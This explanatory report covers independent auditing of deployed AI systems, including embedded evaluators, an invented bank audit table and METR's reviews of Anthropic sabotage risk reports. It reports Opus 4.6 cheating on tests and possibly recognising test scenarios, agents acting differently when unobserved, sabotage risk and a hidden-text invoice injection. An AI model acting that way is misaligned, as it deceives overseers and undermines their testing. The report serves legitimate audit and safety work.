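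Several ways to protect confidential information during an audit come from other industries. Auditors can work at the company's offices on its locked-down laptops, so that no files leave the building. In a merger, the two companies often put sensitive documents in a *clean room*, an isolated environment for analysing them, and admit only a *clean team* of people who take no part in decisions where the information would give them an unfair advantage. An audit firm that serves two rival developers could similarly set up a separate team for each.

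A company can also split the audit so that no single auditor could leak everything, with one team seeing the training data, another the filters and a third the security records. However, the pale grey text on the invoice got through because of a gap between the assistant's document reader, filter and payment tool, and three teams that weren't allowed to share their findings could each miss a gap like that. A split audit therefore needs a lead auditor who can see all the results.

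A more technical answer is the *secure enclave*, a sealed area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer loads its model, the auditor loads the test questions, and only the agreed results come out. This keeps the model's weights secret from the auditor and the questions secret from the developer, who therefore can't train the model to pass them. OpenMined, a privacy software group, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Even with a perfect enclave, the auditor would still have to establish that the model inside was the one customers get, and an enclave can't help the auditor question staff.

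The bank's vendor has less to protect. Its secrets are mainly its prompts, filter settings and payment code, and an auditor could read all three in an afternoon at the vendor's office under a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor says that even this is too dangerous, the bank should ask it to name the specific danger.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, the argument about access moved to whether evaluators should work inside the companies they assess. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models and proposed that frontier companies embed outside evaluators to check that they were doing so. At Anthropic, these evaluators would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The company already published hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still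 the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access".

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, backed an open letter on how this should work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

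- Evaluators are independent of the company, which neither owns them nor pays them according to what they find.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, their access and the terms they work under.
- The company does not retaliate over unflattering findings.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

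The last condition covers the systems, data, tools and offices that senior staff use for comparable risk assessments, as well as candid one-to-one conversations with relevant employees.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to that. Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

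OpenAI moved more cautiously. It first published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors to work to, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November it announced a pilot with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce says its terms fall short of Altman's promise. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. For six weeks, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal evaluations and documents from the safety case. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, and it also had to approve each staff member.

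Access to people is narrower still. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

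OpenAI is right that there is no agreed standard, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) makes the same point. But comparing the pilot with what Altman promised doesn't require one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the pilot is worth having and plausibly satisfies the White House accord, but does not meet Altman's pledge. That assessment seems fair. The pilot can still settle some claims that nobody could test from outside. For example, Apollo Research will assess over four months the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers' control during internal use, which an outsider with a customer account has no way to test.

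### Does access compromise the auditor?

Chiodo thinks embedding is dangerous for a different reason. He told Krywko that auditors who get a badge, a desk and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo's two demands conflict because auditors who talk to staff every day learn the most but are also the most likely to befriend them.

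Apart from friendship, evaluators may be influenced by wanting the company to invite them back. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this may lead them to soften a report, and that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluation, cannot prevent it. Transluce could face this pressure. It and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while negotiating the terms of its second. There is no sign that this has influenced Transluce, which takes no payment for the pilot and has promised to publish which access requests OpenAI declined. Using evaluators with no close ties to the company wouldn't remove the pressure, because those who need early access to the next model have the same reason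 to soften their reports.

Audit firms could fix some of this by rotating the people they embed and having colleagues who have never worked in the building decide the final statuses. It would help even more if the company could not end the access when it disliked a report. Amodei's follow-up essay in November lists embedded evaluators with employee-like access among its principles for legislation, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Unlike a voluntary invitation, a law could give evaluators a right of access for a fixed period.

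For the bank, a few days of interviews at the vendor's office should be enough, and few auditors will be captured in a week.

### The UK institute and the new models

Governments can also restrict an assessor's access to a model. The UK AI Security Institute has typically tested leading models before their release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary agreements with the institute and its US counterpart as among the first of their kind. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until US authorities had tested them.

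Kelly (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the story to Kelly by 25 September.

It is unclear whether the institute later received the models on its usual terms. The reported request was for a delay, not a permanent ban, and once the models were on sale the institute could in principle test them as any customer can. But that would be too late to find a problem before the public did, and customers get only black-box access to the finished product, while assessors need versions without safeguards for worst-case testing.

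The bank might have relied on that work without knowing it. Suppose its contract requires the institute to have tested the upstream model before release, and the vendor switches to one of the September models. If the auditor has only press reports, it should mark the requirement unverified. If the institute confirmed that it did not have the model before launch, the status would change to not met, and the only remedy for the bank and its vendor would be to choose another model.

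## Who can close each gap?

The example in this section and all its numbers are invented. Suppose the bank also uses the assistant for customer service, where it reads customers' accounts and issues refunds. An auditor has checked eight requirements. For each one that isn't verified, the report names a *gap owner*, the party that can make the change or produce the evidence needed to close the finding.

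| Requirement | Vendor's claim | Evidence so far | Status | Gap owner | What would close the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds above £200 wait for a bank employee's approval | "Large refunds need approval" | The payment code enforces the limit, and none of 3,000 varied test refunds got past it | Verified | None | Nothing to close unless the system changes |
| No customer can see another customer's details | "Customer data stays private" | A privacy policy and a design diagram | Unverified | Vendor | Tests with planted details, and logs of which accounts the agent read |
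| Nobody trains a model on the bank's chats | "We never train on your data" | The vendor's contract with the upstream developer | Unverified | Upstream developer | The developer's storage and training records, after an independent check |
| A person responds to every alarm within ten minutes | "A person is always on hand" | Staff responded to 31 of 40 alarms in time; the other nine came at weekends | Not met | Bank | A weekend rota, then alarm records and surprise alarms |
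| The vendor has a written, rehearsed incident procedure | None | The vendor says it has none, and the auditor found none | Absent | Vendor | The procedure and the record of a drill |
| The agent is "safe for vulnerable customers" | The same words | 50 sample chats that the vendor chose | Unverified, because nobody has defined "safe" | Bank, which set the requirement | A definition with a pass mark, then tests against it |
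| The live version is the one the auditor tested | "Every customer runs 4.2" | Matching version labels | Unverified | Auditor, once it has access | A comparison of the live files with the tested ones |
| The agent behaves the same when nobody is testing it | "Consistent in every conversation" | Similar results from test accounts with and without the audit firm's name | Unverified | Nobody today | No known method, though samples of real refunds would help |

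Seven of the eight requirements have open findings, but the evidence shows only one failure, which the bank's rota caused. The vendor will probably get most of the blame, although it is responsible for closing only two of the seven findings.

### Six kinds of gap owner

The vendor is responsible for closing the privacy gap because it built the part of the system that decides which accounts the agent can read. Its diagram shows each conversation confined to one customer's account. To check this, the auditor needs test accounts with planted details, such as an address that appears nowhere else, and must try to retrieve the address from a different account. The logs matter as much as the replies because the agent could read the wrong account without repeating the address, and a customer who words the question differently might then get it.

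The vendor is also responsible for the missing incident procedure. This gap is much quicker to close, because someone can write a procedure in a week and rehearse it in an afternoon.

The vendor can't resolve the training-data finding alone. It states on its website, "We never train on your data", which may be true of the vendor itself. But every chat also passes through the upstream developer's servers, and only the developer has records of what it stored and trained on. The vendor can produce a contract in which the developer promised not to train on the chats, but the contract doesn't show whether the developer kept that promise.

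This kind of gap can stay open for a long time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that companies applying AI tools need to evaluate them in the setting where they will use them, but rarely have the information they need from the developer. The leading developers largely decide what gets assessed, who runs the tests and what the public sees. A small vendor can ask for training records but can't make the developer provide them. Its best hope may be that the developer hires an auditor to check the point once for all its customers.

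The bank is responsible for fixing the slow response to alarms. The vendor promised that "a person is always on hand", but the people who respond work for the bank, so the vendor can't schedule them for weekends.

Whoever set a requirement owns any finding that is open because the requirement is unclear. Here, the bank copied "safe for vulnerable customers" from the vendor's website into its contract without saying what it meant. The auditor could run a thousand conversations and still not know which ones counted as failures. The bank might decide that when a customer mentions suicide, a bereavement or gambling debts, the agent must pass the conversation to a trained employee in at least 99 of every 100 tries. The auditor could then test it, and if the agent failed, the vendor would become the gap owner. (If the vague phrase had come from a regulator, the bank could ask the regulator what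 it meant, or choose a reading and print it in the report.)

The auditor can determine whether the live version matches the tested one, but only with access to the live system. It could then compare the live files with the tested ones, relying on the upstream developer's label for the model. The vendor is holding up the work until it grants access, so the report should give the date by which the vendor agreed to grant it. This sort of access is very new among frontier developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 METR carried out the first outside assessment of a developer's internal systems with employee-like access.

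Nobody can close the last finding today. The auditor used Transluce's method and sent the same requests from two sets of accounts, but the agent might respond to some other sign of a test that nobody thought to vary. "Nobody" is a more accurate entry in the owner column than "vendor", because the vendor could run tests for a year without settling the question. In the meantime, the bank can limit the damage. For example, a daily cap on total refunds, enforced in the payment software, would hold however the agent behaved.

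### How the wrong owner keeps a finding open

If the report had named the vendor as the owner of the training-data finding, the vendor would have tried to help by sending its contract with the upstream developer, then its privacy policy, then perhaps a signed letter from its chief executive. The auditor would have had to reject all three. A year later, the finding would still be open, the vendor would feel badly treated, and nobody would have written to the developer.

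The same could happen with the alarms. If the report told the vendor to "improve human response times", the vendor might make the alarm louder, which wouldn't help on a Saturday when nobody is in the office to hear it.

An auditor can check a proposed owner by asking whether a finding's status could change if that owner did everything it could. If not, the report has named the wrong owner, or only one of several. The vendor can close the privacy finding because it can supply both the test accounts and the logs. It can't close the training-data finding alone, so that finding needs a different or additional owner.

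A party can own a gap without being at fault. The auditor, for example, did nothing wrong by lacking access to the live system. Another party may also have more leverage than the owner. The bank can't produce the developer's training records, but it can refuse to renew the vendor's contract unless the vendor gets them or switches to another model. So it makes sense to record separately who will follow up on each finding. For most of these findings, that will be someone at the bank, which has the strongest reason to want them closed.

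The owner should also be a person, or at least a job title, because naming only "the vendor" doesn't identify who is responsible. Truyo's *CA.L2-3.12.2* reproduces guidance on CMMC, the US scheme for defence contractors. The guidance suggests that a plan for correcting a weakness may name who is accountable for the whole plan and who is responsible for each step, with milestones and completion dates.

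### What the supplier leaves to the customer

Accountants already have a standard way to record which controls a supplier expects its customers to run. A *SOC 2 report* is an accountant's report on a service company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. It can list the controls expected of customers, called *complementary user entity controls* because they complement the supplier's own. *Understanding Complementary User Entity Controls*, a guide from the accounting firm Wolf & Company, explains that these controls directly affect whether the control objectives are met. Whoever reads the report is responsible for going through the list and documenting how their own organisation deals with each item.

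The SOC 2 report for the bank's vendor might include "the customer responds promptly to alarms" on that list. The accountant could find nothing wrong with the vendor's controls while the bank left alarms unanswered every weekend. A buyer who read only the accountant's opinion would miss this. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a SOC report helps a customer assess its risk but does not relieve it of responsibility for that risk.

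A SOC report can also leave out the controls at a vendor's subcontractors. Open Exam Prep's *Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls*, a study guide for accountants, describes an *inclusive* method, under which the report covers the subcontractor's relevant controls, and a *carve-out* method, under which it describes the subcontractor's services but excludes its controls. If the vendor's report carves out the upstream developer, it provides no evidence about what the developer did with the bank's chats. The bank should check for a carve-out before it counts the report towards the training-data requirement.

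CMMC has a similar document, the *customer responsibility matrix*, which sets out what an outside service provider does and what the contractor must do itself. At the highest CMMC level, a contractor that relies on a cloud company for some controls needs evidence that clearly shows which of them is responsible for each requirement. Using a cloud company does not relieve the contractor of its obligations, according to the rule in the Federal Register (2024).

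A vendor could abuse these lists by writing "the customer reviews each refund for signs of manipulation". That would move the vendor's hardest safety problem to the bank, which bought the agent so that staff wouldn't have to review each refund. The bank can refuse such a term, but only if someone reads the list before signing. A customer duty is reasonable if the customer has the staff, information and tools to carry it out. Responding to alarms meets this test, as long as the alarm shows staff what went wrong.

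The EU's AI Act divides duties for high-risk systems in much the same way. The provider, here the vendor, must design the system so that people can oversee it and supply instructions for use. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow those instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Under this division, the provider would be responsible for the alarm and the deployer for the weekend rota.

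Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market takes on the provider's obligations, unless a contract allocates them differently. A bank that puts its own brand on a bought-in system could therefore become responsible for closing many more gaps than the one in the rota.

For now, this part of the Act is more useful to the bank as a model for its contract, which can include the same division, than as law. The high-risk duties don't begin to apply until December 2027, and an agent that only issues refunds probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

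Article 53 of the Act already requires upstream developers to give companies that build on their general-purpose models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. That should help the vendor choose a model, but it doesn't entitle the vendor's auditor to search the developer's training records. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must also define and document who is responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risks, and report the results to the board or its equivalent, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). They can choose who does the assessing. The code concerns very large risks, so it wouldn't settle a question about one bank's chats, but a developer is easier to contact if it has a named person in that role.

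### Fixing, proving, narrowing and accepting

A gap owner can respond to a finding by fixing a control, supplying evidence, narrowing a claim or accepting a risk. Each response affects the status differently, but a vendor's reply to an audit report can easily obscure which one was chosen. For example, "We have addressed this finding" might mean any of the four.

*Fixing a control* means changing the system or the way people run it, such as when the bank adds staff at weekends. The finding closes only after somebody has checked the changed version, and the check should cover anything else the change might have affected. For example, the vendor might tighten privacy by stopping the agent from reading the notes on customers' accounts. If the bank uses those notes to record that a customer is recently bereaved, the change also makes the agent worse at looking after vulnerable customers.

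*Supplying evidence* does not change the system. The vendor may have confined each conversation to one account from the start but not given the auditor the logs. Good enough logs and tests can then close the finding. At its highest level, CMMC lets the assessor re-examine a requirement marked "not met", either during the assessment or in the ten business days after its active phase. The contractor must have additional evidence that it meets the requirement, the new evidence must not materially affect requirements the assessor has already covered, and the assessor must not have delivered the report.

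*Narrowing a claim* means promising less. The vendor could delete "safe for vulnerable customers" from its website, or change it to "passes customers who mention suicide to a member of staff". This may be the honest thing to do, and it will help future buyers. But the requirement is also in the bank's contract, so changing the website doesn't close it. If the requirement had come only from the vendor's claim, there would be nothing left to check, and the auditors should report that the vendor withdrew the claim. They shouldn't mark the requirement "verified" or leave it out, because a reader comparing this year's report with last year's would want to know what happened to it.

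*Accepting a risk* means deciding to live with it. Given the £200 limit and the daily cap, the bank might accept that nobody can prove the agent behaves the same when it is not being tested. This is a reasonable decision, but it adds no evidence, so the status stays unverified. The report can record next to the status who accepted the risk, why, and when they will review it.

Whoever accepts a risk should have the authority to do so, which means the vendor can't accept one on the bank's behalf. The bank can't waive a duty the law imposes on it, and it should hesitate to accept a privacy risk that falls mainly on its customers, who haven't been asked.

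CMMC is more lenient about some accepted risks. Under its rule, assessors count an "enduring exception" as met if the contractor's security plan describes it along with any mitigations. This keeps a contractor from failing every assessment over a problem it can't realistically correct. But it gives "met" yet another meaning, so the bank is better off with separate columns for the status and its own decision.

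### Why a promise leaves a finding open

The vendor tells the auditor it will have an incident procedure by the end of March. It may meet that date, but if the agent starts refunding the wrong customers in February, there will be no procedure to follow, and a status of "verified" would have misled anyone who relied on it. The auditor therefore keeps the requirement marked "absent" and records the due date beside it.

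A promise is still worth recording, especially if something happens when the vendor breaks it. CMMC has detailed rules for this. A contractor that falls slightly short can receive a *conditional* status while it works through a *plan of action and milestones*, a list of the requirements it failed and how it will correct them. For the middle of CMMC's three levels, the rule sets these conditions:

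- The contractor must score at least 80% of the maximum.
- The plan can include only requirements worth one point, although some are worth three or five. The exception is encryption that the contractor already uses but that lacks the required federal validation.
- The plan can't include any of six named requirements, among them the system security plan and the logs of who enters the building.
- A *closeout assessment* must confirm within 180 days that the contractor has corrected everything on the plan. Otherwise the conditional status expires.

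A later contracting rule in the Federal Register allows the department to award a contract to a company with conditional status. So a contractor can be eligible for a contract by promising to fix its failings, but only for 180 days and only for lesser failings. The requirements on the plan remain "not met" until the closeout assessment.

The rule also specifies who can confirm the correction. If an outside assessor certified the contractor, an authorised or accredited outside assessor must close the plan. If the contractor assessed itself, it also closes its own plan. In both cases, a senior official must then affirm that the contractor complies, and do so again every year.

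The self-assessed version has mattered more since July 2026, when the defence department, now called the Department of War, suspended the next phase of CMMC, which was due to start on 10 November. That phase would have included the move to mandatory outside assessments for contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). In *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the department blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and said that the existing self-assessments would continue, along with some government-led ones. The underlying rule, including the 180-day limit, remains in place, according to BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that by late October the department's review had produced several short-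 and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems.

The Cyber AB told the review that there is no substitute for third-party verification and that the defence industry has already tried self-assessment without success. It has an obvious interest in this view because it accredits CMMC's outside assessors. Outside assessment is also a real cost, particularly for small firms. But letting contractors close their own findings would be a return to self-assessment.

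The bank could copy much of this scheme, with some changes. A 180-day deadline is long for an AI system, since the upstream developer may replace the model twice in that time, and it is far too long for a privacy leak. CMMC's rule that only minor requirements can wait seems the most useful part. The bank might give the vendor 30 days to write and rehearse an incident procedure, but refuse to let the agent read accounts until the privacy requirement is verified.

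The bank should probably make its closeout checks broader than CMMC's, which cover only the requirements on the plan. In fixing one of those, a contractor could break something that passed the original assessment. Engineers call this a *regression*, and it is common in software.

Evidence can also change after the auditor has seen it. CMMC requires contractors at its highest level to keep the evidence files for six years and to record a *hash* of each one, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The vendor could do the same for its logs and test results with almost no effort, which would make later disputes about what the auditor saw much quicker to settle.

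### Why the auditor shouldn't design the fix

An auditor who finds that one customer can see another's address may know exactly how to prevent it. A small vendor with no security specialist might ask the auditor to design the new access rules. If the same auditor returned six months later to test those rules, they would be assessing their own work.

The auditor would then be checking its own work. It would have a commercial reason to pass the design, and even a scrupulous auditor would tend to test for the attacks it had in mind when it designed the rules and would likely miss the ones it had overlooked. Accountants call this a *self-review threat*. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 generally bars accounting firms from designing financial information systems for the listed companies they audit.

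Auditors can still help, and Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to include recommendations. An auditor can explain what went wrong and what result they need to see, but leave the vendor to choose how to achieve it. For example, an auditor might write, "A customer who supplied another customer's reference number received that customer's address; the system must refuse such requests even when the reference number is genuine." That gives the vendor plenty to work with and leaves it free to find a solution the auditor hadn't thought of.

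If there is only one sensible way to meet a requirement, an auditor who describes the required result has more or less described the fix. Small vendors may also struggle to find anyone besides the auditor with the right skills, since few people know how to secure AI agents. The vendor could then hire one firm to design the fix and another to test it. If it can't afford that, the auditor could advise on the fix and have someone else retest that requirement. At the very least, the report should disclose that the auditor helped design the fix.

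People can carry the same conflict from one employer to another. For example, an engineer who built the vendor's access rules might join the audit firm a few months later. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit roles in either direction.

A larger vendor or developer can also use *internal auditors*, who work for the company but report directly to its board. They can check a repair the week it is finished, long before the outside auditor returns. Gomez and colleagues expect internal auditors to have deeper and more continuous access than most outsiders, although their independence is more doubtful when they are in-house than when the company hires an outside firm to do its internal audits. The vendor can use their checks to judge whether it is ready for a retest, but the checks can't replace the retest if the bank's contract requires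 an outside assessor.

### Do companies act on outside findings?

The best evidence so far comes from the frontier developers, and it isn't encouraging. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026, looked for public signs that companies had responded to what outside evaluators found. (The Belfer Center is a research centre at Harvard.)

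The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them. They then picked out 211 adverse findings that were based on evidence about identifiable models or developers and that might indicate a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own published safety frameworks. The researchers had set criteria for significant risk beforehand, and 179 of the 211 findings met them.

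For 154 of those 179 findings (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response. To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

Governments didn't do much better. The researchers documented that governments had made some use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings in policy, but only one case involved binding action.

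The study behind the 86% figure measured only public, attributed responses, so the figure is not the share of safety problems that companies ignored. A developer would count as not having responded if it fixed a weakness without telling anyone, or if it announced a new safeguard without mentioning the evaluator whose work had prompted it. Companies have ordinary reasons to do both. Describing a fix can help attackers work out what the weakness was, and few companies enjoy crediting their critics. The sample also consists of published reports, so it may miss problems that evaluators raised privately and developers fixed before publication. Developers had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026.

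Some of the researchers' judgements are also open to dispute, such as whether a response was proportionate to the risk. A developer might reply that a finding concerned an old model, or that a safeguard elsewhere in the product already dealt with it. Casper helped write Brundage and colleagues' proposal for frontier AI audits, and so has publicly supported stronger outside checks. That doesn't make the count wrong, but it would be useful for a second team to test it by applying the same criteria.

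However, the 25 public responses can't be counted as 25 closed findings. A company that announces a new safeguard has shown that it responded, but someone still has to test whether the safeguard works. The number of problems that companies actually fixed could therefore be higher or lower than the headline figure.

The study shows fairly convincingly that an outsider usually can't tell from public documents whether a serious finding led to any action. This may be partly because most of these evaluations lacked the procedures that a contract or a regulator can provide. The Belfer Center compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that formal arrangements for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently.

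The bank can put a small version of those arrangements into its contract. The vendor would have to reply to every finding in writing within, say, ten working days, and state whether it intends to fix the control, supply evidence, narrow the claim or ask the bank to accept the risk. If it says someone else is responsible for the gap, it would have to name them. The auditor would then retest whatever the vendor had changed and record the date, version and result beside the original finding. If the vendor had already fixed the problem without announcing it, this process would let it get credit for the fix.

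## What have assessments of deployed AI systems found?

Few published assessments go through a system requirement by requirement, as the bank's audit does in the invented example. The closest are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which rate the company's argument one claim at a time. Other assessors have had less information. One team scored 16 AI companies from public documents alone, and New York State's auditors examined how a city agency enforces a law on hiring software. Most of the shortfalls these assessors found were claims without enough evidence, and they rarely showed that a claim was false.

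### METR's first review of Anthropic

In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's models were unlikely to commit sabotage and put the risk from the models then in use at "very low, but not fully negligible". Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes by itself, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for duties that its safety policy might later impose, and released it with an internal review and a review by METR.

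The requirements were Anthropic's own claims. Its report described nine ways Claude Opus 4 might cause such harm, for example by undermining safety research, and argued that each added little risk. It also gave three general reasons for confidence: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about two months. Anthropic gave the reviewers the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier tests and answers to their questions. The reviewers asked Anthropic to complete an *assurance checklist* of assumptions that their conclusions would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability, which would make it look safer in tests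 than it was.

A company can fill in a checklist incorrectly, by accident or on purpose, so METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. This is weak evidence because one employee is unlikely to know about every item on the checklist.

A follow-up question was more useful. Anthropic had first answered in the checklist that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a poorer guide to what the model is doing, and Anthropic's case relied partly on monitoring that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

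Anthropic gave METR estimates of *effective compute* to show that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. Effective compute measures how much computation a model's performance would have required with a fixed set of methods. METR had no direct way to verify the estimates, so they would count as unverified by the bank's standard.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was low. It agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it rated and "mostly" agreed with the other two. The final review still listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. METR defined significant issues as disagreements that create meaningful uncertainty about a claim without changing the report's main conclusion. Two of them concerned how far Anthropic could trust the model's written reasoning and its behaviour in tests. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the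 actions needed for some kinds of sabotage.

An earlier draft had listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic revised the report to address many of METR's points, so the final counts apply to a version that METR had already helped to improve.

### Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

Anthropic sent METR a similar report about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. This time the reviewers received an unredacted version, a draft of the internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepted the main conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, though with more reservations.

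| METR's rating | 2025 pilot (16 claims) | Opus 4.6, February version (15 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 14 | 9 |
| Mostly agree | 2 | 5 |
| Uncertain | 0 | 1 |
| Claims with at least one significant issue | 5 | 8 |

The figures make the decline look somewhat larger than it was. The 2025 ratings are for a report that Anthropic had already revised in response to METR, while the Opus 4.6 ratings are for the report as METR first received it. The two reports also made different claims.

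METR marked as "uncertain" the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. The assessment had already missed some milder misbehaviour, so it might have missed other problems too. METR had also caught the model cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tests, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although the set-ups and detection methods were not identical. METR suspected that the model could recognise some of Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, which would make good behaviour in them less informative. None of this shows that Opus 4.6 had hidden goals.

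The other major disagreement was about what the model could do. Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on its abilities was a survey in which none of 16 employees believed the model could, with better tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR found in another Anthropic document that three of the 16 had originally said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them.

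The follow-up may have been innocent, since the five may have misread the question. But employees may feel pressure to change an answer when they learn that their employer wants to discuss it, and METR could not tell how much this had mattered. The result is weak even at face value. If the 16 were a random sample, then by the formula for clean runs, up to about 17% of staff could still believe that the model could do the job. A survey also measures only what employees believe, so METR recommended tests that could directly establish a limit on the model's abilities.

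Anthropic settled several smaller points by answering METR's questions privately. The company had dismissed one test result as unreliable without giving the score. METR asked for the score, learned that it was low, and dropped its objection. Anthropic also disclosed that another test, in which the model had seemed worryingly good at working unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

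METR acknowledged that its confidence rested partly on evidence outside Anthropic's report, namely that customers had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence against frequent, obvious failures, but an assessor working before the launch would not have had it.

Anthropic revised its report by 3 March. In response, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. METR (2026) published both versions of the review, which lets readers see what the company changed after criticism. It recommended reading the earlier version because that one assesses the report as originally received.

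### How fast is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about a different danger, that AI could automate enough AI research to lead to catastrophe. The reviews show how much an assessor's confidence can depend on access.

In May 2026, METR published its reviews of the section on this risk in Anthropic's February report, which covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Staff surveys were a problem here too. METR objected to the number of people surveyed, the framing of the survey and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that well-calibrated answers to similar surveys had been hard to get in its own earlier research. These objections concern the evidence, so Anthropic's conclusion could still have been correct.

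A month later, METR (2026) reported on a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, before its release. METR had ordinary API access, its knowledge of earlier models, and a small amount of information from Anthropic. To find the limit of the model's abilities, it ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, so METR could not set an upper limit, though the model still sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely" unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and that a more confident answer would need more time, tests and information from the developer.

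This finding had two gap owners. METR needed to write harder tasks, and Anthropic needed to supply more information.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, gave assessors a much more explicit argument about misaligned models. It breaks the case into eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, and lists its own limitations. One is that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe", which is close to what METR had been arguing since the pilot. (The report also includes an assessment by Claude, which could hardly be less independent.)

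METR reviewed two parts of the August report under very different conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, because the company had engaged them before it announced employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's publication review.

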